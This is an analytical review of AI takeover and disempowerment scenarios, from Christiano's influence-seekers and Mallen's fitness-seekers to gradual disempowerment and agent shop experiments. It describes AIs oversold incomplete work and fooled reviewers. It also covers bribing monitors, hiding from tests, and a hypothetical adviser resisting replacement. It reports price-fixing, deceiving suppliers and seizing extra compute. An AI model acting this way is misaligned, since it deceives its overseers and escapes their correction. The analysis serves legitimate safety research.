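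This explains the breakdown but not why it would be permanent, since people have rebuilt after wars and disasters. Christiano answers that powerful influence-seeking systems would remain and that people probably couldn't get rid of them. To survive people's efforts to remove them, though, those systems would have to understand who was trying and how. A cascade can therefore delay the need for broad awareness until after the crash, but it doesn't clearly remove that need. Ngo reread the essay and became less confident in the scenario, partly because the essay doesn't distinguish between shocks people could recover from and shocks they couldn't.

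Even without a crash, leaders may discover that they no longer control police forces, bureaucracies and armies as these automate. In Christiano's example, military leaders issue an order and find that it has no effect. They panic and order a response, but the response depends on the same kind of system. For this to happen, each system needs information about little more than its own chain of command.

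### Whether the story ends in military force

Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the long-term effects of AI, thought the essay would give readers the wrong picture. A Vox article had described the danger as machines that are very good at persuading people. In a comment on the essay, Shulman argued that the scenario does end with robot armies, because AIs that seek influence eventually control or create military force that people cannot overcome.

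Christiano agreed the article was mistaken and said he counted control of the military as a central example of influence. But he expected people to lose before any robot army could defeat a united humanity, since there are "easier ways to fail than to win a clean war". Shulman accepted that AIs could act earlier against a divided humanity, but said they would end up controlling the means of coercion either way. Vanessa Kosoy was less sure that AIs would need an army. She could imagine them taking over mostly by persuasion, with most of the fighting between people.

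If Shulman is right, that affects which AI systems have to defect more than what each must know. An AI that runs an army's logistics or aims its weapons works inside the army, so it need not understand armies from the outside, as a conqueror would. It could stop obeying its commanders while knowing nothing about the rest of the world, and they would still have lost control of the force.

Foreign armies are a bigger problem for the AIs. Shulman imagined a world in which AI systems had taken over the United States and China while Japan's AIs and robot army remained under human control. Humanity as a whole would lose its future only if Japan's systems also failed, for local reasons, or if the other AIs planned against Japan. Such planning would require knowledge of states, weapons and alliances.

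An AI that seeks influence gradually needs global awareness when it has to defeat or hold off opponents outside the institutions it already runs. It would not need that awareness if every armed institution failed on its own, but so many separate failures would require a very strong common cause.

### AIs that mainly want to do well in training

The misbehaviour of current AIs looks less ambitious than Christiano's influence-seeking. *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), by Alex Mallen of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes AIs whose main motive is to do well in training, in evaluation or in selection for deployment. The classic example is the reward-seeker, which wants a high reward for its current "episode", the set of actions that share one reward. Mallen's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) discusses how such AIs might end human control.

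Mallen thinks fitness-seekers are safer than AIs with ambitious goals. People can often satisfy them with something small, such as a high score. Copies of a fitness-seeker don't share a goal, so one reward-seeker would report another if that raised its own reward. Fitness-seekers are also easier to notice, because the current episode is their only chance to get what they want and many of them don't care if someone finds out later.

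The length of a fitness-seeker's episode affects how much of the world is relevant to it. If its reward arrives when it finishes one piece of software, it has almost no time to take over anything, so it may know a great deal about governments and have no reason to use that knowledge. A takeover could become a way of getting the reward if the AI is given a longer task or treats its entire deployment as one episode.

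The "deployment influence seeker", which wants to be the AI that does the work, is the member of the family closest to Christiano's scenario. Mallen explains how developers might create one by accident. Suppose they test an AI by truthfully offering it control over its own training in an isolated environment. A reward-seeker takes the maximum reward and reveals itself. An AI that wants to stay in use declines, because it expects the developers to withdraw any AI that accepts. If the developers keep removing the AIs they catch, they may end up with one that is better at hiding.

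### Four ways that fitness-seeking could end in disaster

Mallen's four routes differ in what they require the fitness-seeker to know, and in who or what finally takes control.

| Route | What the fitness-seeker must know | What completes the loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Work that only looks good | How people check its work | Usually a later AI that the bad work failed to make safe |
| Motives that change in deployment | Its own task at first, then how copies share files and messages | An AI with new, long-term aims |
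| Manipulation by others | What someone is offering and whether they will pay | The person or AI making the offer |
| Enforcing an outcome | Whether it could get what it wants by force and keep it | The fitness-seekers themselves |

A fitness-seeker tries to do well only in ways that someone might check, so its work may look good without being good. Redwood Research calls this "Potemkin work". Developers can use a benchmark to test whether a change makes an AI more capable, but they can't easily test whether a safety argument is sound. Sloppy AI work could therefore harm safety research more than it slows the growth of capabilities, and leave developers with false confidence in their plans. Mallen adds that if safety depends mostly on people rather than automated research, the delay from sloppy work could even help.

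Some evidence of this behaviour already exists. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt described long, difficult projects with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The models often oversold incomplete work, and their reports sometimes convinced AI reviewers, occasionally even those told to look for that exact type of cheating. Greenblatt did not think the models had coherent misaligned goals. He saw about a 70% chance that the problem would be much smaller within a year, but expected it to persist on work that experts struggle to judge.

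An AI can do all this knowing only its immediate setting. But bad safety research only removes a protection against some other threat, and does not itself disempower anyone. If that threat is a later AI that plans a takeover, the later AI needs global awareness.

An AI might begin with modest aims and acquire larger ones during deployment. It might receive a very ambitious task, or hide a mistake and then have to keep it hidden. Or it might find that "reward" means nothing outside training and begin to consider what else it wants. Redwood Research points out that this may only have to happen once. If one task in 100,000 caused such a change, a company running a million tasks a day would have about ten cases daily.

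A single AI with long-term aims is not yet a disaster, because the other AIs don't share them. But it has a reason to spread its aims through shared memory files, chat channels or code, and AIs that care only about their current reward have little reason to resist. To spread its aims, the AI needs to understand one company's systems. What the AIs need to know after that depends on the new aims, but they will eventually need to understand the wider world if those aims require power over it.

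**Manipulation by others.** Because a fitness-seeker is easy to satisfy, it is also easy to bribe. An ambitious AI could promise rewards to the AIs that monitor it, and they might believe the promise because keeping it would take so few resources after a takeover. The monitors would have to understand only the offer and the chance of receiving the reward. The briber would have to understand the wider plan, but if the briber is a person, there may be no AI that needs global awareness.

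Mallen also considers a stranger version, about which he is quite uncertain. An AI might start helping whoever seems likely to end up in power, without any contact between them, because it expects them to reward past helpers. This requires much more knowledge, since the AI must first predict who will end up in power.

**Enforcing an outcome.** A fitness-seeker might take control because that is the most reliable way to get even a small thing. If it is 99% sure that people will keep providing what it wants, and a failed attempt would leave it with nothing, then taking control is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 99%, as in a sudden takeover. If political upheaval lowers its confidence that people will keep providing to 70%, the required chance of success also falls to 70%.

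The AI might learn how far to trust people from its dealings with one developer, but it needs global awareness to estimate its chances of taking and keeping control, as in a sudden takeover. It might need less of that awareness at the start if earlier AIs had already left the developer with little idea of what was going on. It could then steer the company's research from the inside. Redwood Research considers the risk of takeover high if AIs are still fitness-seekers when they could easily take over, though Mallen has some doubt that AIs this capable would still be fitness-seekers.

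### An adviser in a ministry

Suppose a housing ministry uses an AI to write policy memos. Officials score each memo, and the developer retrains the AI on the scores every month. At first, one memo in ten recommends that another decision go through the AI. Officials score these memos slightly higher, because the AI writes best about matters it already handles. If each retraining raises the odds of such a recommendation by 20%, the share of memos containing one grows from 10% to about 50% after a year and 90% after two. The AI's remit grows with that share, although the AI doesn't know it has a remit. It needs to know only its task, because retraining on the scores causes the growth.

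A later version has learned that a wider remit makes the ministry more likely to keep it, and that an audit unit decides every spring whether to renew the contract. In February it gives the head of the unit unusually quick and flattering help. It also recommends moving the ministry's records into a system that only it can search well. This plan requires knowledge of the organisation, because an adviser with no representation of the audit unit could not time its help to the renewal.

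As the adviser succeeds and its remit expands, it also learns about the world outside the ministry. Officials ask it about the treasury's budget rules, then about court cases over evictions, then about how the police should carry out evictions. The adviser gained its position without this knowledge, but now has some of what it would need to defend that position.

Eventually the ministry decides to replace the adviser, and the adviser considers refusing to hand over the records. It can tell from the payroll that the staff who used to do its job have left, so it concludes that the ministry can't manage without it. It may be right about that and still fail, because the treasury could pay for an emergency team, a court could order a shutdown, and the police could cut the power. An adviser that overlooked these institutions would probably cause an expensive scandal and then be replaced. But if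 the treasury, the courts and the police all depended on advisers with the same flaw, and those advisers refused to cooperate in the same week, the housing adviser could succeed without having thought about any of them.

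## Loss of human control that no AI system plans

When retraining widened the housing adviser's remit, the adviser gained power without having any concept of power. Could humanity lose control of its future in the same way, with no AI at any stage understanding what was happening? In a planned takeover, an AI uses foresight to choose actions that gain it control. Without that foresight, something else would have to lead to such actions. Reinforcement, selection and human planning can each do this in part, and researchers have described whole catastrophes that depend on them. The main doubt is whether people would really fail to correct systems that don't resist correction.

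### What can replace an AI's foresight

An AI can see that more computing power would be useful only if it knows at least that it is a program and that it does better on better hardware. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* describes how a system could learn to act in ways that get it more computing power without knowing either. Suppose programmers give a system more computing power and its results improve. Training then reinforces whatever the system was doing around that time. If the programmers bought a bigger machine because the system was running unusually long jobs, it will submit more long jobs.

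Such a history might even leave an AI wanting computing power for its own sake. Arbital compares this to human curiosity. People want to learn things that will never help them survive or have children, because their ancestors learned from reward long before they could plan.

But reinforcement can only strengthen behavior that has already worked. If purchases start to require a committee's approval, running long jobs may no longer lead to new machines, and the system will have no explanation for the change. It might find another method by trial and error, but it can't prepare for an obstacle it has never encountered.

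Selection requires even less of an AI, because no individual system has to learn anything. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2023 that evolutionary pressure generally favours selfish species, probably including future AIs, and that this could lead to human extinction (cited in Kulveit, Douglas et al., *Gradual Disempowerment*, 2025). Selection can favour a type of AI that has no selfish motive, as long as its behaviour leads people to run more copies of it.

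Suppose one type of office assistant stores its notes in a format that only it reads well, so its customers rarely switch. It starts with 1% of all deployments and grows by 10% each period, while the number of other assistants stays the same. After *n* periods, its share of deployments is

1.1ⁿ ÷ (1.1ⁿ + 99).

The type still accounts for less than 10% of deployments after 25 periods, but for about 54% after 50 and 99% after 100. None of these assistants needs to know that the others exist.

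The speed of this change depends on the difference between the growth rates. If the other assistants grew by 8% a period, the first type would take about 250 periods to reach half of all deployments, instead of about 48. People could also reverse the trend by removing a tenth of the first type's copies after each period's growth, which would shrink it by 1% a period (1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99). But they would have to notice the problem and be willing to give up a product that many of them had chosen.

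Even if systems with a certain trait made up 99% of deployments, that would not amount to control, since people might still make every important decision. Selection can explain why the trait becomes common, but not why the systems that have it hold power.

People may hand AI systems power, or supply the strategy themselves. Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, had no understanding of Iran or of nuclear weapons. Its makers chose the target and planned the attack. A far more capable AI might likewise break into networks and write propaganda on the orders of an intelligence chief, who decides whom to attack and when to hide. If the chief seized power this way, almost everyone else could lose it permanently, even though the AI had no goals of its own.

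This moves the strategic awareness from the AI to a person, and the two together still have it. The difference matters for prevention because conspirators need access to the AI and usually have to communicate with each other, which gives police and auditors something to look for. A person can also direct only a limited number of systems at once.

Most delegation is much less dramatic. A manager lets an AI choose suppliers because it chooses well, without considering effects beyond the department's budget. The larger scenarios depend on millions of decisions like this one.

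### Getting what you measure

Christiano's influence-seekers appear in the second half of *What failure looks like*. The first half describes a slower failure, which arises because some goals are easier to measure than others. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many kinds of persuasion and see which ones work. Helping Bob decide whether he *should* vote for Alice is harder, because there is no quick way to tell whether the help was any good.

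Christiano expects machine learning to widen this gap, because it can try very many strategies for any measurable goal. He thinks it will be better at reducing reported crimes than at preventing crime, and better at increasing people's wealth on paper than their real control over resources. Institutions already tend to favour what they can measure, and AI would strengthen that tendency.

For a while, people could notice the problems and choose better measures. Eventually the system would become too complicated for human reasoning, and they would have to automate that job as well. The automated systems doing it would also learn by trial and error from something easy to measure. Police statistics might keep improving because the police hide their failures and suppress complaints. Investors might think their money was changing the world when they were really paying advisers to make them think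 so.

An AI could contribute to this loss of control with very little knowledge. A police department's system might learn that a longer complaint form reduces the number of complaints, without understanding what complaints do in a democracy. If officials planned to replace the complaint count with a survey of victims, a more capable system might predict a worse score and recommend against the survey. That would require some knowledge of the department, but none of armies or rival AIs.

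It is debatable whether such a system is misaligned. The officials asked for fewer complaints and got them, but they wanted safer streets. Christiano presented both halves of the essay as results of failing to solve "intent alignment", the problem of building AI that tries to do what its users want. It is not always clear which failures belong to this problem. Christiano classed AI propaganda that drives everyone insane as a separate problem, but a commenter replied that it looked like an extreme case of getting what you measure.

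### Losing influence over the economy, culture and the state

Kulveit and colleagues describe a loss of control that could happen even if every AI followed its instructions. They argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well today partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. These systems also depend on human work and thought, so they break down if they serve people too badly. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

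In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and workers have received about 60% of GDP for more than a century. A person can buy a coffee because many others have reasons to grow, ship and brew it, and because she earns money from work that somebody wants. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and people moved on to others. If AI becomes better at nearly all mental work, people may have no other work to move to, and wages would then stop being their main source of money.

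Ordinary business decisions would drive this loss of control. A company that checks every AI decision will be slower than one that doesn't. Employers must pay minimum wages and social security contributions for people but not for AI. Workers who expect AI to take over a profession may not train for it, which makes that outcome more likely. Kulveit and colleagues illustrate the danger with a simple model in which wages rise at first, then collapse before AI can do every task.

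People might live comfortably on investments or government payments while losing their say in what the economy produces. In a worse outcome, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to afford necessities even though the economy is very rich.

Culture has a similar safeguard. In the past, ideas that badly harmed the communities that held them tended to die out with those communities. AIs could write, spread and respond to ideas themselves, so an idea might thrive even if it ruined the people who believed it. Kulveit and colleagues see a small early example in "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes manipulative personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text became training data for later models. Another company's model, Llama 3.1 405B, would act like Sydney after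 a few lines of prompting. The harm was slight, but a pattern of behaviour had spread between AI systems without any of them having to plan it.

Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. This need is weaker in countries that live on oil revenue, so their rulers can attend more to elites and soldiers than to citizens. AI could weaken it much further. An automated force might fire on a crowd when human soldiers may refuse to, and a good enough surveillance system could stop a protest before it began. Such a system would need to know a lot about the population to do the job that officials gave it, but it wouldn't have to foresee that the public would lose its last means of removing the government.

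Using one of the three systems to protect another could leave people dependent on the one doing the protecting. If the state taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, for example, citizens would depend on a government that no longer depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because the state would have to keep serving its citizens with much less reason to do so.

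The argument has a gap if the AIs are obedient, because whoever gives the orders could order them to stop. Kulveit and colleagues reply that leaders would increasingly rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass and what existing laws mean, and that competitors would displace leaders who resisted. This makes it plausible that leaders would not order the AIs to stop, but it doesn't show that they would be unable to. If they still can, a few owners and officials could keep control while most people lose it.

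### Small harms that add up to a collapse

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) emphasizes fragility more than dependence. It contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, in which a superintelligence causes sudden ruin, with an "accumulative" one, in which smaller disruptions weaken society over many years until an event it might once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Fake videos have made it hard to agree on basic facts, governments watch their citizens constantly, and criminals break into networked household devices. Then a cyberattack that uses AI shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and years of distrust make it hard for governments to cooperate. Regional conflicts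 grow into larger wars.

No AI in this story needs a plan or a misaligned goal, since human greed, crime and bad policy can cause the damage. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly classes gradual loss of control as unintentional and as emerging from many systems rather than from a single agent or event.

The hardest step to explain is why the collapse would last. Kasirzadeh responds to the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects by arguing that today's world is far more interconnected. COVID-19, for example, quickly disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. Interconnection explains how a crisis could become global, but it doesn't explain why the collapse would be permanent, since countries recovered from the pandemic's disruption.

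The scenarios differ in whether they need misaligned AI and in who holds power at the end.

| Scenario | Does it need misaligned AI? | What the AIs must know | Who or what ends up in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| People use AI to seize power | No | How to carry out their orders | The people giving the orders |
| Getting what you measure | Yes, as Christiano presents it | Their task and score, and perhaps one organisation | Systems that pursue easily measured goals |
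| Gradual disempowerment | No | Their own jobs | Institutions that no longer need most people |
| Accumulative collapse | No | Their own jobs | Perhaps nobody |

Some of those jobs require wide knowledge. For instance, an AI that plans a country's defence has to understand foreign armies. But it doesn't have to use that knowledge to gain or keep power for itself, because people and competition cause the loss of control.

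### Why people might not correct it

Carlsmith focuses on power-seeking AI because he finds other routes to catastrophe less convincing. A system that doesn't seek power can do harm only with the power it already has, and it won't try to keep that power when people try to stop it. He compares such harm to nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but doesn't resist being cleaned up. He therefore finds it much harder to see why people would fail to notice, contain and correct the problem in time.

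This is a strong objection if the problem is one faulty system. An engineer who finds that a scheduling program is wasting electricity can turn it off, and the program won't hide or bargain. The objection is weaker if the trouble comes from thousands of systems that mostly work well.

People might not notice that they are losing control, because many of the usual warning signs would be missing. In Christiano's scenario, people do get richer for a while, and experts disagree about whether anything is wrong. AI systems might seem no worse than corporate lobbyists or corrupt officials. If wages rise before they collapse, as in the model Kulveit and colleagues use, even workers might see little reason to object until late in the process.

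Even if people did notice, some of them would defend the systems. Kulveit and colleagues point out that tobacco companies spent decades using their money to influence governments and public attitudes. AI companies already have a financial reason to oppose some regulation. An AI doesn't have to protect its own position if its owners, customers and suppliers will do it instead. Many governments eventually restricted smoking, however, so such resistance can delay a correction without preventing it.

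Competition is a more serious obstacle. Christiano expects that some states might slow down but would quickly fall behind economically and militarily. Kulveit and colleagues add that the more a restriction costs, the more reason companies have to evade it. If only some countries accept the cost, the strongest economies may be those whose people have the least influence. Kulveit and colleagues regard limits on AI as stopgaps that need international cooperation to work well.

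Dependence also makes correction more disruptive over time. A hospital that introduced an AI scheduler last month can return to its old method tomorrow. After ten years, the staff who knew that method may have left, and the hospital may treat twice as many patients as the old method could handle. Turning the AI off would still be easy, but patients would suffer.

These replies show how correction could fail, but not that it will. Kulveit and colleagues believe that people can still intervene. Much depends on whether people act while their work still gives them leverage, since a strike can't stop a factory that runs without workers.

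### Would society put up a fight?

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), Jedlička argues that gradual scenarios leave out most of what people would do about them. Jedlička objects that Kasirzadeh's scenario and that of Kulveit and colleagues both rely only on feedback that makes the danger worse, when feedback can also slow a process down. For example, if AI takes people's jobs, they may organise, vote for restrictions or sabotage the machines.

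Jedlička points to the Luddites, who destroyed textile machinery in England in 1811 and 1812, and to the farm workers who attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Resistance to AI has already included hunger strikes, attempts to corrupt training data, and a 2023 writers' strike that demanded protection from AI. Many of the workers AI now threatens are highly skilled professionals, who may organise more effectively than earlier workers did.

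Countries are also likely to respond differently. The European Union has a tradition of protecting workers and regulating markets, while the Chinese government can control the technology and public discussion of it. Jedlička therefore doubts that one process would disempower people everywhere. Kulveit and colleagues would probably answer that countries that hold back lose ground to their competitors. In that case, different policies would protect people only if the more cautious countries stayed strong enough to maintain theirs.

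Jedlička's main proposal is that society may change abruptly before the technology does. He calls this a "social singularity", the point at which expectations about advanced AI become strong enough to redirect its development. A prediction that AI will soon surpass people could then turn out to be false if it frightens people into preventing that outcome.

The criticism that these scenarios unfold too smoothly is fair, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed. By Jedlička's own account, the machine-breakers often had little lasting effect. He accepts that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order, and that events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest interrupted them. He also imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", people who would fight to protect AI because their jobs and profits depend on it. They would provide the defence that Carlsmith thinks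 such systems lack.

### What a study of real conversations found

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, January 2026) was the first large study of whether using an AI assistant disempowers people. It analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of its four authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

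They define a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not really her own, or her actions conflict with her values. A transcript seldom shows someone's true values, so the researchers mainly measured the *potential* for each kind of distortion. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, including purely technical ones, and a more capable one rated the rest on a scale from none to severe. In a comparison with human ratings, more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level.

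Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort someone's beliefs, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). In typical examples, the assistant confirmed a user's belief that spies were following him, or that he was a prophet. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software.

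The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048% of conversations, the user seemed to have adopted a distorted belief and acted on it. In 0.018%, the user had taken an action that conflicted with their values, such as sending a message the AI had written and later regretting it. These figures are probably too low, because people don't always return to the chat to describe what went wrong. At 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 0.076% would mean 76,000 severe cases daily.

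To study changes over time, the researchers used a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025. They could not tell why. New models came out around then, but different people may also have started leaving ratings, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems.

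Users rated these conversations more positively than average, even when they seemed to have adopted a false belief, perhaps because they hadn't realised it was false. This is direct evidence for one part of Christiano's scenario, since approval is easy to measure and can rise while people become worse informed. But training on approval may not always make the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues used a standard preference model, which predicts the answers people would prefer, to choose among Claude's answers to 360 artificial prompts. The share of disempowering answers changed little.

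The study tells us much less about society as a whole. It covers one company's assistant and analyzes each conversation separately, so it can't follow a person over several months. It also deliberately excludes much of what matters for gradual disempowerment. Losing a skill doesn't count unless the person needs it to understand the world or act on their values. Software development made up about 40% of use and looked almost harmless, although a company that can no longer write software without AI has become dependent on it. Sharma and colleagues note that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without the distortions they measured. A country could therefore let AI run its economy even if these distortions were rare, and its people could keep firm control of their government even if they were common.

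Tracking that larger change would require different data. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AIs make, and the complexity of new laws. They admit that such figures would be hard to interpret, because many of these societal systems have no outside standard for how well they serve people.

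## Gathering resources through ordinary trade

AI's share of GDP might also rise because an AI is trying to get rich. A misaligned AI could sell things people want, save the proceeds and reinvest them, without fighting anyone or deceiving officials. Shopkeepers do this without understanding armies or foreign governments, so an AI could gather considerable resources with only local knowledge. The difficulty comes when it needs to use its wealth despite opposition from people who don't want it to have any.

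### From a first sale to a growing business

Suppose a company lets an AI agent run an online shop that sells spare parts for coffee machines. The company wants good service and a modest profit, but the agent has learned to maximize the balance under its own control, regardless of how the company wants to use the money.

The agent needs a bank account. Banks open accounts for people and companies, so someone has to lend the agent a name, and here the company has already done so. The agent must know its spending limit and who reads the statements. It also needs something to sell. It notices that customers keep asking for a rubber seal that the manufacturer no longer makes, and it finds a workshop that will make them for $4 each. It tries a price of $6 for one week and $8 for the next. At $6 it sells 100 seals and makes a profit of $200. At $8 it sells 70 and makes $280, so it can choose the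 higher price without knowing why 30 customers went elsewhere.

Then the workshop starts charging $5, because rubber has become expensive. A disease may have killed rubber trees in Thailand, or car makers may want more tyres, but the agent's best response is much the same either way. The economist Friedrich Hayek made this point about tin in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). When tin becomes more expensive, people use less of it, and they don't need to know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal. Prices condense a lot of distant information, and an AI with a narrow view of the world can use them as easily as a person can.

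To reinvest, the agent puts $100 into advertising and $100 into a second kind of seal, then spends more on whichever earned more. Even if agents chose badly most of the time, a few would grow rich by luck if people ran enough of them. Armen Alchian, another economist, argued in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) that markets keep the firms that make a profit, whether they planned well or were lucky. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads. Only one road has petrol stations, so before long only the travellers on that road are still going, though none of them chose it for that reason. Similarly, if 1,000 trading AIs each had an even chance of failing every year, about one would still be in business after ten years.

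Keeping the money is easy at first because the state provides most of the protection. A shopkeeper relies on banks, courts and police to protect her savings, and only has to keep her password secret and pay her taxes. The agent gets the same protection as long as everyone regards the balance as the lawful property of the company that let the agent use its name.

### How well AI agents run shops

Anthropic has tried most of these steps with a real business. In 2025 it put a version of its Claude model, nicknamed Claudius, in charge of a small shop in its San Francisco lunchroom. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the shop as a preliminary test of whether AI can manage and acquire economic resources. Anthropic concluded that it "would not hire Claudius", which lost money, partly because staff talked it into selling them tungsten cubes far below cost.

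By December, according to Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025), newer models were running machines in San Francisco, New York and London, and weeks with a loss had largely disappeared. Claudius could now always see what it had paid for its stock. One of the most useful changes was making it check prices and delivery times before it answered a request. Adding a second AI as chief executive helped less. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, but it approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds.

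The remaining mistakes often involved facts from outside the shop. An engineer asked Claudius to agree in advance on a price for a large quantity of onions in January. Both AIs were ready to sign until another employee told them about a 1958 American law that bans onion futures. Claudius also offered to pay someone $10 an hour to guard the fridge, well below California's minimum wage. The underlying model's training data may well have covered both laws, but Claudius did not apply them when it planned. Claudius also could not make payments itself, so a person checked every purchase.

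Simulations let researchers compare many models on the same business. Andon Labs, the company that built the shop with Anthropic, also runs Vending-Bench 2, in which a model gets $500 and a simulated vending machine and has a year to make as much money as it can. Some suppliers cheat or go bankrupt, deliveries arrive late and customers demand refunds. Early in 2026, Futurism reported an average final balance of just over $8,000 for Claude Opus 4.6 and just under $5,500 for Gemini 3 Pro. By September, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gave these averages over six runs:

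| Model | Developer | Average final balance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | $11,182 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | $10,537 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $9,235 |

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000. The best model earned about a quarter of that, though it still multiplied its money 31 times. The newest model in a family doesn't always do best, as the two Claude models in the table show.

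Claude Fable 5.2 did worse still, finishing twelfth, according to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12*, published by the Chinese outlet 新智元 in November 2026. The model recognised the simulation and recalled the paper about it. It took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and suspected that its trading partners were fake. It also ordered too little at a time to get wholesale prices. Its suspicion may have caused this caution, or it may trade cautiously anyway. Either way, knowing a lot about its own situation did not make it good at business.

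Real shops have proved harder to run than simulated ones. *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由*, a summary by technews (2026), reports that the best models could run a physical vending machine at a profit by the end of 2025. In April 2026, Andon Labs gave one AI agent a shop in San Francisco and another a café in Stockholm. Both businesses were still losing money in September, because rent and wages cost far more than keeping a vending machine in someone else's office.

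The San Francisco agent, Luna, began with $100,000, a three-year lease and instructions to make a profit. It advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported soon after the opening that Luna had also muddled staff schedules and placed large unnecessary orders. Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. Five months after the opening, a reporter for the news site SFGate found the shop empty on a sunny weekday afternoon. According to the reporter's account, quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), the balance had dropped to $60,000 and sales did not come close to covering the cost of running the AI.

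*When an AI Agent Opens a New Store* reports that Axel Backlund, one of the founders, thought Luna could do each task of a shopkeeper but might lack "a strategic element". That could mean noticing that the neighbourhood doesn't need another shop full of candles and board games, which requires knowledge of only one street and its customers. Luna's failures therefore suggest that current agents often don't understand a market well enough to make money in it, not that a successful trader would need to understand the world.

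### Learning to keep prices high

A business can earn more if its competitors also keep their prices high. Cartels usually keep prices high by agreement, which is illegal in most countries, but simple programs can learn to do so without one. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues had programs compete by setting prices in a simulated market. Each program remembered recent prices, tried new ones and repeated those that had earned more over time. Nobody told the programs about collusion, and they could not exchange messages.

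The programs still settled on high prices, which typically raised their profits 70 to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. To find out why, the economists forced one program to cut its price. The other cut its price in response, which made the first cut unprofitable, and then both gradually returned to their old prices. The programs had learned by trial and error to punish a competitor for undercutting, and they needed no knowledge beyond the task and its score to do so.

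The programs usually needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, and a real firm could hardly set bad prices for that long. Language models remove this obstacle because their training text already covers competition. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer tested agents based on GPT-4 in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024). The agents reached prices above the competitive level within a few hundred rounds, though their instructions only told them to pursue long-term profit. Small changes in the wording of those instructions also changed how high prices went, so a shop owner could start a price-fixing scheme without meaning to.

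More recent agents have colluded openly. In Vending-Bench Arena, models run competing vending machines at the same location and can email each other. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Claude Fable 5 was the only one of three models to propose price-fixing. It had earlier called the practice "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", then considered passing it off as "market stabilization". It also planned to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer that depended on it for supplies. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, and Claude Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If both models were equally inclined to collude, a gap that large would still appear by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 also had more chances to collude because it sent other agents about six times as many emails. However, Andon Labs found that a larger share of its emails concerned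 coordination, too.

The behaviour does not increase with every new model. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 colluded less than its predecessors and earned less. Among the models tested by August, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). The three models that Andon Labs tested in September did not collude, but they did deceive their suppliers. Opus 5.5 invented price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

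All of this requires knowledge of a few competitors and suppliers. Fable 5 knew that price-fixing was illegal, but it mainly responded by explaining the law away. These results come from simulations, and some of the models recognised this, so they might behave differently with real suppliers. They could also fix prices more carefully if they thought the police were real.

### Taking resources that nobody offered

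An AI might also take what it needs instead of earning it. Developers have described several cases in which an agent obtained extra computing resources without being asked.

In 2024, the Japanese company Sakana AI reported that its automated researcher, The AI Scientist, had sometimes run into a time limit on its experiments and tried to edit the program to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Also that year, OpenAI described a security test in which the computer that its o1-preview model was supposed to attack had failed to start. The model found a badly configured control system and used it to start a new copy of the target, which let it obtain the answer. OpenAI noted that the model had gathered more resources when its goal proved impossible, and had used them in an unexpected way.

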